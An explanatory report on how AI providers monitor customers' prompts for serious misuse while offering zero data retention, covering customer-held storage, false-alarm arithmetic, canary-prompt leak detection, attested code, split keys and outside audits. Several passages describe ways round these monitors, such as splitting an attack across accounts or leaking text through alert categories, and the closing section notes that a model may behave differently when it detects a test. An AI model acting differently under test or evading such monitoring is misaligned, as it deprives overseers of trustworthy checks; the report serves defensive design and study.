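As predicted, the data retention requirement was unpopular. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that some banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR.

The legal objection is overstated. The GDPR allows storage on several grounds, and American health privacy law does not require a provider to delete charts immediately. Anthropic tells organizations with health data that they do not need zero data retention (ZDR) if they use its HIPAA arrangement, which allows retention with encryption, access controls and audit logs. OpenAI lets hospitals that have signed its healthcare contract use some of its retention tiers for patient data.

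The practical objections were stronger. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than 100 customers. An enterprise that adds another trusted data vendor has to tell all its own customers and update its contracts. Many firms are also bound by rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. The customers accepted that a person should check flags, but wanted that person to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared for the work.

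For the hospital, this matches the principle that a cloud company has no authority of its own over patients' charts. The customers Anthropic consulted generally understood the value of monitoring and objected mainly to strangers holding and reading the text. A compromise was therefore possible in which the provider's software looked for misuse and the customer kept the records.

### Two systems that leave the text with the customer

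OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on August 19. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect patterns across related interactions while still offering zero data retention. According to Convective, OpenAI began releasing it to API customers in phases on September 22.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal business applications. A staff assistant probably qualifies, but a chatbot for patients might not. Anthropic can change or withdraw this temporary arrangement, for example in response to misuse, and its real-time classifiers still screen all traffic. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that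 EFS had entered public beta.

Under PSP, when the emergency physician asks about a lethal dose of an opioid, the hospital's software sends the question and chart to OpenAI's model, and a classifier scores them. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the hospital's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must ensure its settings don't delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record, but no copy. If the hospital has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI cannot open the record with its own key alone.

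Automated systems can then compare the physician's question with related ones. If they find a worrying pattern, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The hospital gets the full alert and can investigate it with information from its own systems. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. If it does, the hospital can appeal, and can show OpenAI the conversation to prove that the question was part of an emergency department's normal work.

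With EFS, the hospital's inputs and outputs go into cloud storage it controls. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons. When they find something, they create what Pogorelec calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The hospital's security team retrieves the case and investigates. If the hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed deployment, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

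| Step | OpenAI's PSP, with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Text that goes into storage | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Inputs and outputs in a rolling window |
| Place | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | The customer's Amazon or Google storage; Microsoft support to follow |
| Keys | The customer's, alongside OpenAI's | The customer's, if it chooses this option |
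| Automated analysis | OpenAI's systems | Anthropic's systems, or the cloud company's |
| What the provider's staff learn | Category and severity of an alert | No conversation content |
| What the customer learns | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who investigates | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| Appeals | The customer may share content with OpenAI | No procedure in the September announcement |

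On August 24 OpenAI and Anthropic still seemed to disagree widely. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia explained that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Eight days later Anthropic announced a system that lets the customer hold the case and also sends the customer the alert. This brought it close to OpenAI's position on who reads the text. Under PSP, OpenAI's staff do not see a conversation even when the software flags it, and Anthropic now let customers choose review that did not involve its own staff.

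EFS is free, but the hospital's cloud company charges for storing and moving the data. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital that switches on only the storage has not ruled out review by Anthropic's staff. Under EFS, a hospital cannot submit new batch jobs, such as summarizing a thousand charts overnight. If it uses a customer-managed key, it also cannot force the covered models to answer in a fixed format, such as the fields of a form. Anthropic's HIPAA contract generally excludes beta features unless it lists them, so a hospital should ask whether the contract covers EFS before sending any charts.

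Both systems still depend on software that can read what the company's staff cannot. The Stack points out that customers under EFS must store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Gogia, the analyst, thinks such designs are feasible and that verifying them is the hard part. Hardware can provide some proof that only approved software had access. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, is optimistic about such methods, but in *Improving Safety with Privacy* also names remaining difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because a customer who carefully checked last month's software may know nothing about the current version.

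### What zero retention leaves out

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a narrower commitment than its name suggests. OpenAI offers several related arrangements, and customers need its approval to leave the default.

| OpenAI's tier | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses, in OpenAI's logs for up to 30 days | Applies unless OpenAI approves something else |
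| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, apart from rare images and files | Features that store data remain available |
| ZDR | None, apart from rare images and files | OpenAI also overrides requests to store responses through its main interfaces |
| ZDR with PSP | Encrypted records in the customer's storage | The customer must set up and maintain the storage |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted records on OpenAI's machines | No human review unless the law requires it |
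| Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff may read it |

OpenAI can move a customer out of the tier it selected. It reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after telling those customers in writing. It can then move them to Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off). It can use Safety Retention instead if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and people may then read the flagged text.

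A hospital that has promised patients that no outside company stores their charts can keep that promise while using the model only as long as OpenAI keeps the model eligible. It should therefore either promise patients less or plan to stop using the model when a notice arrives. The advance warning gives it a chance to stop, which protects it if it has another model ready.

Even while ZDR is in force, both companies may keep data when the law requires it. OpenAI also retains images for manual review and legal reporting if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR agreements so that it can enforce its usage policy. It also states that if its systems flag a session, it may retain the inputs and outputs for up to two years, "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place".

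That last exception is hard to reconcile with EFS. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has moved to the customer's storage. But Anthropic's current documentation lists the two-year rule under a heading about retention that applies regardless of arrangement. Flagged text is what a hospital worries about, so it should ask Anthropic to state in the contract which rule applies to a flagged chart under EFS.

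Ordinary product features can also put data outside ZDR. If a hospital developer uploads a chart through either company's file-storage feature, ZDR does not cover it, and it may be stored until someone deletes it. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block such features under ZDR. Its HIPAA arrangement automatically rejects most ineligible requests, so a hospital may be safer under that arrangement even though it stores more data.

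OpenAI's prompt caching can leave encrypted numbers computed from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours, which saves computation when a similar prompt arrives. These numbers are closely related to the activations from which researchers have recovered prompts. The encryption and short lifetime make the risk of someone recovering a prompt small, but not zero.

Companies that host models have their own rules, so a hospital that uses OpenAI's models on Azure has to read Microsoft's terms as well. In an older version of those terms, from January 2025, Microsoft describes files and stored conversations as remaining in the customer's own Azure resource, where the customer can add its own encryption key and delete the data at any time. Those provisions cover data that features store but don't cover abuse monitoring, so a hospital could delete every file it uploaded without affecting what the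 monitoring system holds. Google both makes and hosts models. Where it manages a deployment of Claude, it processes the data and keeps whatever the 30-day rule requires. Anthropic refers customers to Google's terms for the details.

### People without an enterprise contract

Consumers don't have these options. Axios reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to people on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and PSP is for eligible business and API customers. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for consumers because the company already retained their conversations.

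So a woman who types at home about her own illness has a stronger claim to decide than a physician at work, but much less choice. One explanation is that banks can negotiate terms and she cannot. Another is that EFS and PSP are designed to rely on an organization that can investigate its own members, and a person with a private account would be investigating herself. If she were planning a poisoning, an alert sent only to her would be useless or would teach her how to avoid triggering another.

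This is a good reason for the provider to receive her alerts, but it does not explain why the provider should hold all her text in readable form for a month. OpenAI's Private Retention tier already combines automated monitoring with a general ban on human review, on OpenAI's own machines. Offering consumers something similar would somewhat reduce the company's ability to investigate, but it would not require her to have a security team.

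### Who reads a thousand false alarms

Suppose a provider's customers hold a million sessions a day, 10 of which are seriously harmful. The provider's software detects 90 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. These invented numbers are generous about the software's accuracy.

- Harmful sessions that it flags: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless sessions that it flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
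- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 percent

More than 99 percent of the alerts are false, even though the software wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand. Harmless sessions are so common that the few it flags by mistake outnumber the harmful ones, nearly all of which it catches. For half the alerts to be real, the software would have to flag no more than about one harmless session in 110,000.

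If each alert takes five minutes to check, a day's alerts take 84 hours, which is full-time work for eleven people. Over a month they would read about 30,000 harmless sessions, many of them about someone's medical or legal troubles, to find 270 harmful ones. A policy of reading "only flagged content" can therefore still involve reading many innocent people's sessions.

A stricter threshold gives reviewers fewer sessions to read but misses more harmful ones. If false alarms fell to 0.01 percent and detection to 70 percent, reviewers would see about 100 false alerts and 7 real ones, and would miss three harmful sessions a day instead of one. Adding a second, more careful program is often better. If it kept 90 percent of the real alerts and 5 percent of the false ones from the original thousand, reviewers would see about 58 alerts, 8 of them real. The second program reduces privacy only slightly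 because no person reads the alerts it discards.

Looking across sessions can also help, but only if the software learns what is normal for each account. Suppose a weak sign of trouble appears in 1 percent of harmless sessions. If sessions were independent, three harmless sessions chosen at random would all show it only once in a million times. This is the statistical appeal of keeping text for a month. But a person's sessions are not independent. An emergency physician who asks about lethal doses this week will probably ask again next week, and software that counts each question as new evidence will rate her as more and more likely to be a poisoner.

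EFS gives these alerts to customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security chiefs at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". If 4,000 hospitals shared the million sessions equally, each would have 250 sessions a day, about as many as ChatEHR had in its early months. Each hospital would get a false alarm every four days and a real alert about once every 15 months.

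That workload is manageable, but it gives a hospital reviewer little practice at recognizing attacks. The reviewer would clear about 110 false alarms for every real attack and might change jobs before seeing one. The provider's eleven reviewers would see nine real attacks a day and learn what they look like. But the hospital's reviewer knows that the emergency department asks about lethal doses, and could dismiss that alert in seconds. Local review is therefore better at clearing innocent people and probably worse at recognizing a skilled attacker.

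The companies that shaped EFS may not have felt this problem much. Anthropic spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the largest American banks, which have security departments that already watch for misconduct by insiders. A rural hospital may have one person who handles security along with other IT work. It could pay a specialist firm to review alerts, but it would then be sending patients' charts to another outsider, which it wanted to avoid.

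Moving the review queue to the hospital also protects patients' privacy better, because hospital reviewers already owe them confidentiality, but it may be worse for a physician, whose question about a lethal dose now goes to her employer instead of a stranger. The hospital should send alerts to a small security team outside her chain of command and forbid that team to pass on anything except evidence of serious misuse. Otherwise the monitoring may deter physicians from asking legitimate questions, such as whether they misread a scan.

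The hospital will also need its own readable log, because a Safety Case contains no text and Gogia warns that PSP is not a forensic record for the customer. He thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. If the hospital deletes its logs quickly to protect patients, it may receive an alert about a conversation it can no longer reconstruct. A sensible minimum is to keep the log for as long as the monitoring window, under the same restrictions on reading.

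### When the customer is the culprit

A customer can be trusted to act on its own alerts when it is the victim. A hospital, for example, wants to know if someone has stolen its password or if a technician is writing attack software. But if the director of a small laboratory were using the model to develop a biological weapon, an alert sent only to the laboratory would warn the director that the misuse had been detected.

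PSP handles this case better because OpenAI also gets a signal and can suspend the laboratory without reading any conversations. But the signal's category and severity may look the same for a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. OpenAI must then act on thin evidence or ask the laboratory for more. The appeals process works well for honest customers, who have every reason to show the context, but it lets a guilty director choose which conversations to share.

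In its September announcement, Anthropic promises that flags go directly to the customer, but leaves open what signal, if any, it keeps for itself. Even without one, its real-time classifiers still screen individual requests and should detect a director who asks plainly for a weapon. But Anthropic could miss a director who spreads the work over many harmless-looking sessions, which is the kind of misuse it introduced retention to catch.

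Screening customers in advance narrows the gap. Both companies decide which organizations may have ZDR, and a large hospital is much less likely than an anonymous account to be a front for a weapons program. But approval is based on the organization as it was at the time, so it is little evidence about a director hired a year later or a subsidiary that someone has quietly taken over. The customer-held design works well when an organization has a few bad members, but it offers much less protection when the organization itself is the attacker.

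OpenAI's Safety Retention tier is meant for serious suspicions, since it allows people to read flagged text. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first. This protects the hospital from having its charts opened without warning, but the laboratory's director would see the same notice as a reason to stop using the account. A provider could reserve the right to delay notice when it has specific evidence against the organization itself, and have someone outside the investigating team approve each delay. That would slightly weaken the promise to honest customers, who would have to trust the provider not to make delay routine.

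### Attacks spread across customers

An attacker may also use several customers' accounts at once. Suppose a thief has passwords from a hospital, a law firm and a bank, and asks for a third of an attack plan through each. A provider that held 30 days of everyone's text could compare the three accounts. If each customer's text is in its own storage, each customer's security team can see only its own third of the plan, which may look like one slightly odd conversation.

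OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among its reasons for PSP, but its announcement refers only to "related interactions" and does not specify whether these can come from different customers. Anthropic gives the same reason for storing text, and its announcement does not specify this either. If the software can combine records from the hospital and the bank, it catches more attackers, but the separation between customers is weaker than the words "your own storage" suggest. If it cannot, customers have gained privacy, but some of the detection that the June rule was supposed to provide is lost.

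Alerts can partly fill the gap. OpenAI could notice that three customers produced similar alerts in the same week. Providers also keep account records, which would show, for example, whether the requests came from the same network address. These clues work best against careless attackers, and they depend on at least one of the three fragments looking suspicious enough to cause an alert. When a cloud company runs the safeguards, an attacker can also use one account on Amazon's cloud and another on Google's, and neither company sees both.

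Customers could agree to let the provider's software compare short numerical summaries of flagged conversations across accounts, without moving the text itself. This would probably catch a thief who uses three stolen passwords to split an attack across accounts. But a summary precise enough to match two halves of an attack may also reveal something about a patient, so a hospital should negotiate over the summaries as it would over the text. In particular, it should ask who can see a match.

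## Enforcing the rules with attested code and split keys

A hospital cannot check whether a company is honoring a zero-retention agreement, because once a prompt leaves the building, the hospital cannot see whether the company deletes it or secretly copies it. In 2026 the security firm Dragos found a partial test, which was to send text that would raise an alarm if anyone used it.

### Two million bait prompts

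From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a web link that existed nowhere else and a working key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use either, so any use meant that a person or program had read that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breached providers, other theft of prompts, and services that ignored zero-retention settings. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), none of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos told it.

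In the largest breach, someone stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and within hours tried some of the keys in them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that some of these keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag. This does not prove that the companies had kept text they promised to delete, because a thief copying requests on arrival could take every prompt even if the provider deleted them all on time.

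The evidence about one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, is harder to explain innocently. The lab's systems opened the links in more than half the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. This also happened when Dragos reached the models through American companies that resell them. Software can open a link without storing the prompt. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its full link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Outside the prompt, Dragos had shown the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so somebody must have kept a copy.

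OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many companies that host models, announced the main commercial consequence in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three of those companies and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's entry point for one model), some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three companies as of December 1. They may not be the three that Dragos found.

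*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese edition of the same article, relays the explanation that MiniMax, a Chinese model maker, then gave. MiniMax's security monitoring had been taking links from some forwarded requests, storing them in a security log and automatically visiting some of them. It did this to zero-retention requests too, so the monitoring itself broke the retention promise. MiniMax found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked, and it has switched the mechanism off on the routes it confirmed. A hospital that permits scanning should also forbid the scanner to act on what it reads, since a link in a chart may open a patient's private file.

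The three breaches do not establish a failure rate for the industry. Bait also detects only people who act on it, so an employee who reads a chart out of curiosity and closes it goes undetected. The study's most useful general lesson is that longer routes expose prompts to more companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that requests took, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. A zero-retention flag binds the company that accepted it, but every company along the route can read the prompt. A hospital that contracts directly with the company running the model avoids most of these intermediaries. It can also plant its own bait in an invented patient's chart at almost no cost.

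### How a machine earns a key

Bait reveals a broken promise only after the text has been copied, whereas confidential computing tries to prevent the copying by keeping text encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the shielded part of a processor. The difficulty is deciding when to give a TEE the decryption key. The security company Pattern Labs explains how this works in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper written with Anthropic.

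1. The machine measures the code. It computes a fingerprint of the program, of the operating system beneath it and of the startup process. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. The hardware signs the measurement. The environment also creates a fresh pair of keys, a public one that anybody can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it and never leaves. The signed statement, the attestation, contains both the fingerprint and the public key.
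3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published value for the code it has approved.
4. If they match, the verifier locks the decryption key with the public key and sends it over. Only the environment that made the attestation can unlock it.

The signed attestation must include the public key. Otherwise a dishonest host could forward a genuine attestation, attach its own public key, and receive the decryption key.

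When the hospital sends a prompt, its own software can act as the verifier. If the emergency physician asks about a lethal dose, the software requests an attestation, checks it, and encrypts the question and the chart so that only the approved code can read them. The cloud company's other programs carry the encrypted text but cannot read it, and the answer is encrypted on its way back too. A thief who copied requests on arrival, as Dragos thinks happened in October, could not have read them.

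Some products sold as confidential inference work differently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an arrangement in which the service provider decrypts the prompt before forwarding it to the protected environment. This can keep the model's weights secret from the cloud company, which can still read the chart. The hospital needs to ask where decryption happens, because "confidential" in a product's name may refer only to the weights.

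### Writing permission rules as key rules

With ordinary encryption, anyone who knows the key can read the text. A key service instead holds the key and releases it only under conditions written in a policy, so access depends on authorization under that policy, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. The hospital can make its rules about who may look part of the policy, and software can then enforce them.

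| Permission rule | Condition for releasing the key |
|---|---|
| Software may scan every prompt | The requesting code has the approved scanner's fingerprint |
| Hospital clinicians may read a random sample | An approved program has picked the record at random, and a clinician on the hospital's list requests it |
| The cloud company's reviewer may read a prompt flagged for serious misuse | The approved scanner has signed a flag for that record, and the required parties agree |
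| Records last 30 days | The service destroys the key on day 30 |
| Nobody reads charts to improve an unrelated product | No condition releases the key |

The first row shows how monitoring code can read text that no person can. The service releases the key to the scanner because of the scanner's fingerprint. The scanner then reads the physician's question inside the protected environment and sends out only a safety signal, such as "poisons, medium severity". The company's engineers have no fingerprint, so they can't get the key themselves. They can propose a scanner that also prints the text, but its fingerprint would be different and the service would refuse it the key.

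The signal also needs limits. If each alert gives one of 16 categories and one of 4 severities, there are 64 possible messages, so an alert can carry 6 bits of information. A letter of the alphabet carries about 4.7 bits, so a scanner with a dishonest author could spell out a 12-letter name in ten alerts. Capping the number of alerts for each account helps, as does having outsiders read the scanner's code before anyone approves it.

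Key rules also can't control what people do with the text after reading it. A reviewer may remember a diagnosis, and a hospital manager could use a physician's question against her, so contracts and staff rules still have to limit what the text may be used for.

A more serious weakness is that the policy can be changed. The most convenient key service is the cloud company's own, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who takes over an administrator's account there could simply edit the policy to give themselves access. Their example concerns stolen model weights, but the same edit would open stored prompts. Running the key service on the hospital's own machine avoids this, though few hospitals could do the difficult engineering well. Another option is to run the service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it.

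They also suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline until someone needs it, and logging each use. This would suit human review of prompts, because a hospital that gets one false alarm every four days could easily have someone switch the service on each time. The scanner needs constant access, so it should have a separate key.

### Splitting a key among three parties

If one administrator can edit the policy without anyone else's approval, that administrator in practice decides who gets permission. Splitting the key among several people prevents any one of them from having that control. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for doing this in 1979.

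Let the secret key be 7. Arithmetic is modulo 11, which means counting on a clock with eleven hours, so that 0 follows 10. Someone (ideally a program inside a protected environment, so that no person ever sees the whole key) picks a random number, here 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Each party gets the value at a different point:

- The hospital gets f(1) = 10.
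- The provider gets f(2) = 13, which is 2 on the clock.
- An independent reviewer gets f(3) = 16, which is 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two parties can trace it back to x = 0.

- Hospital and provider: going from x = 1 to x = 2 changes the value from 10 to 2. That is −8, or 3 on the clock. One step back from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7.
- Provider and reviewer: going from x = 2 to x = 3 changes the value from 2 to 5, which is again 3. Two steps back from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 on the clock.
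- Hospital and reviewer: two steps change the value from 10 to 5. That is −5, or 6 on the clock, so each step is 3 and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.

One share alone doesn't help anyone find the secret. The hospital knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, so the hospital's share doesn't make any of them more likely. This example has only eleven possible secrets, which anyone could try in a minute, but a real 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values.

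Changing the number of shares required changes who has power over the text. If one share is enough, each party holds the whole key. If all three are required, the line becomes a curve with an x² term, which two points cannot determine. Suppose each party has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of its share to a thief or a dishonest employee, and a 5 percent chance of being unreachable or refusing when there is a good reason to open a record. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar ones.

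| Shares needed | Who can open | Who can block | Chance of a wrongful opening in a year | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Anyone | Only all three together | 3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | Any two | Any two | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | Only all three together | Anyone | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of the three key shares looks clearly best for flagged prompts. It makes wrongful opening a hundred times less likely than a single key held by all three parties would, and it rarely blocks a justified request. But the calculation assumes that the parties fail independently, and they may not. If the provider pays the reviewer, or all three store their shares with the same cloud company, one bribe or break-in may yield two shares.

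The two-of-three rule also deals with the laboratory director who uses a model to develop a biological weapon. When a customer adds its own key, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is in effect a two-of-two arrangement, because either side can keep the record closed, as the director would. With a third share, the provider and the reviewer could open the flagged conversations without asking him. A hospital that accepts the same rule gives up its veto over particular prompts by agreeing in advance that the provider and the reviewer may overrule it in a case of serious misuse. In return, it gets a reviewer whom the provider has to convince.

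Physicians and patients hold no share, so the hospital and the provider could combine theirs to browse physicians' questions without the reviewer knowing. One remedy is for the key service to notify the reviewer of every opening. Requiring all three shares is better for uses that are never urgent, such as letting raw activations leave the machine, because delay does little harm.

Whoever combines the shares of a split key holds the whole key and could open every other record encrypted with it. The parties can avoid this by giving each conversation its own key, or by sending their shares to attested code that opens one named record and then erases the key. For this reason, split keys and attestation work best together.

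### Designs that exist and designs on paper

Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer a reference design in which an ordinary program on the host starts the protected environment and carries encrypted messages to and from it. Inside that environment, a generic loader decrypts the model and the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer. Because the loader contains no secrets, anyone can read its code, and the same loader can serve many models.

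Large models run on specialized processors, mostly GPUs, which must also be inside the protected boundary. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, have the necessary features built in. Others can only be attached to a protected main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this second approach is not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the two processors. They do not cover the connections among multiple GPUs running one model, so a hospital using a very large model would have to ask about those.

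Since 2024, Apple has run a system of this type, Private Cloud Compute, for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The device encrypts a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and nobody can alter the log's earlier entries without detection. Apple publishes the software so outside researchers can examine it. Administrators cannot log in to the servers remotely, and the servers delete each request after answering it. The only logs and measurements that can leave the servers are of types Apple specified beforehand. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a tampered machine.

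Under Apple's rule, nobody may read a request, including Apple. For a woman asking about her own illness at home, this is much stronger protection than a promise of limited human review. But a server that keeps no record of requests cannot detect that the same account has tried 500 versions of a forbidden prompt. A hospital that wants to catch such slow attacks needs an encrypted record and rules for opening it, in addition to the public log and the closed servers.

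Other writers propose using similar hardware to monitor AI development. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save fingerprints of the model weights in their memory. An inspector could later check these against the developer's account of its training, without the developer publishing the weights. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues suggest adding a processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to check that the chip's work follows agreed rules. Both proposals apply the hospital's idea on a larger scale, using code that has full access but outputs very little. They are much further from use, and governments that distrust each other would have to trust whoever makes the hardware.

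### What it costs and how ready it is

Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid this hardware. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin, Deng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for larger models and longer inputs. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, so it matters less when the GPU does a lot of computing for each piece of data. Hospitals should therefore see little slowdown, because their prompts are long. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues found a loss of 4 to 8 percent on the same type of GPU.

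Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out protected machines, but private inference is still a small business. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, estimates that hosts relying on this hardware handle at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. The leading companies are moving toward private inference, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing it. Until such a service covers the model a hospital wants, the hospital has to either use a less suitable model or accept weaker protection.

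Software updates may be the largest ongoing burden. Each update changes the fingerprint, and the key service rejects the new version until somebody approves it. If every hospital takes two weeks to review an update, a known security hole stays open that long. But a provider that can approve its own updates can also approve a scanner that copies charts. One reasonable compromise is to let any two of the three keyholders approve an emergency update, provided that its fingerprint goes into a public log immediately and the third keyholder can examine the update afterward.

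### Approved code can still be bad code

In November 2026 an intruder broke into NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the break-in to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran models on its servers. The flaw let the intruder run code on one server. On November 8 the intruder could have observed requests while that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. NEAR AI fixed the flaw before publishing the report on November 9.

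Attestation identifies which code is running but doesn't detect flaws in it. Nobody had hidden SGLang, and the company meant to run it, so its fingerprint would have matched however many flaws it contained. How much reassurance a matching fingerprint gives depends on how well the code was reviewed beforehand.

Miller reports that one of the three hosts OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. He takes the names from a post on X, and OpenRouter has confirmed only that Phala published an incident report. Three removals are too few to show that protected machines are less safe than ordinary ones, but Phala's apparent removal is a reason to be less confident that hosts with this hardware will avoid being removed.

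Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that reviewing the code properly involves two separate jobs. Someone has to read the source code, the version that programmers write, to make sure that it does not leak the prompt or the weights. Then someone has to check that the program on the machine was built from that source, because whoever built it could have slipped something in. If the provider does this alone, the hospital has to take its word. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who builds from the same source gets exactly the same program. The provider publishes its version, the reviewer builds another, and they compare the fingerprints of the two. Where this is impractical, the reviewer can use tools that compare the finished program with its source.

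A protected environment usually also contains libraries and other components that neither the provider nor the hospital wrote, and the tools used to build it may be compromised. Researchers showed at a 2016 security conference that one set of build tools arrived over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise including as little outside code as possible. A hospital can do little of this work itself, which is another reason to give one of the three shares to a reviewer who can. An auditor may also want to run its own tests inside the same hardware.

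### Trusting the chip and whoever can touch it

Every attestation depends on a secret signing key that the chip's manufacturer installed or vouches for. If that key leaks, or the manufacturer misuses it, a false attestation looks the same as a true one. Amazon's Nitro system requires even more trust in a single company, because Amazon both designs the protection and runs the machines. An outside firm has checked Amazon's claim that its operators cannot get in. That helps, but a hospital that chose the hardware to avoid trusting its cloud company must still trust it to some extent.

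In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks that require physical access to a server.

| Attack | What it broke | Cost of the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Memory protection in Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel's attestation on servers with that older memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with newer memory; the stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's protection for GPUs | Under $1,000 |

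Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to withstand physical attacks, as both companies had said before. AMD said it had no plans to release a fix for TEE.fail. This position is unhelpful for AI inspection because the host has physical access to the hardware, and the hospital often wants protection from the host.

How much this matters depends on the threat. The hardware still stops a curious administrator working remotely, an intruder who gets into the host's ordinary software, and an employee who would read prompts if it were easy. Those people probably pose most of the danger to a patient's chart. Few cloud companies would risk their business by having technicians attack their own servers. A government that wanted to hide a forbidden training run in its own data center would have the time, the money and the machines, so proposals for monitoring AI development are much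 more exposed to these attacks than the hospital is.

The hospital's main concern should be forged attestations. Someone who extracts a signing key from a server they physically control can use it to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the hospital's software would accept the signature. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from machines that its cloud company lists as being in the company's guarded buildings. The hospital would then have to trust the company about where its machines are, but this takes much less trust than relying on the company not to read the charts.

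## Letting an outside auditor in

Even when attestation confirms which model answered, a hospital can't tell whether that model behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether the provider's monitoring would catch the difference. Someone outside the provider has to check, and in 2026 the provider mostly decided who could do so and how much the auditor could see.

### How far in an auditor can go

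| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model's answers, through much the same interface customers use | Errors and harmful answers to questions the auditor thinks to ask |
| Partial internals | Activations, word probabilities, or the reasoning a model writes before it answers | Signs that the model recognizes a test or misstates its reasons |
| Full weights | The model itself, to run, alter and retrain | Abilities that safety training hides without removing |
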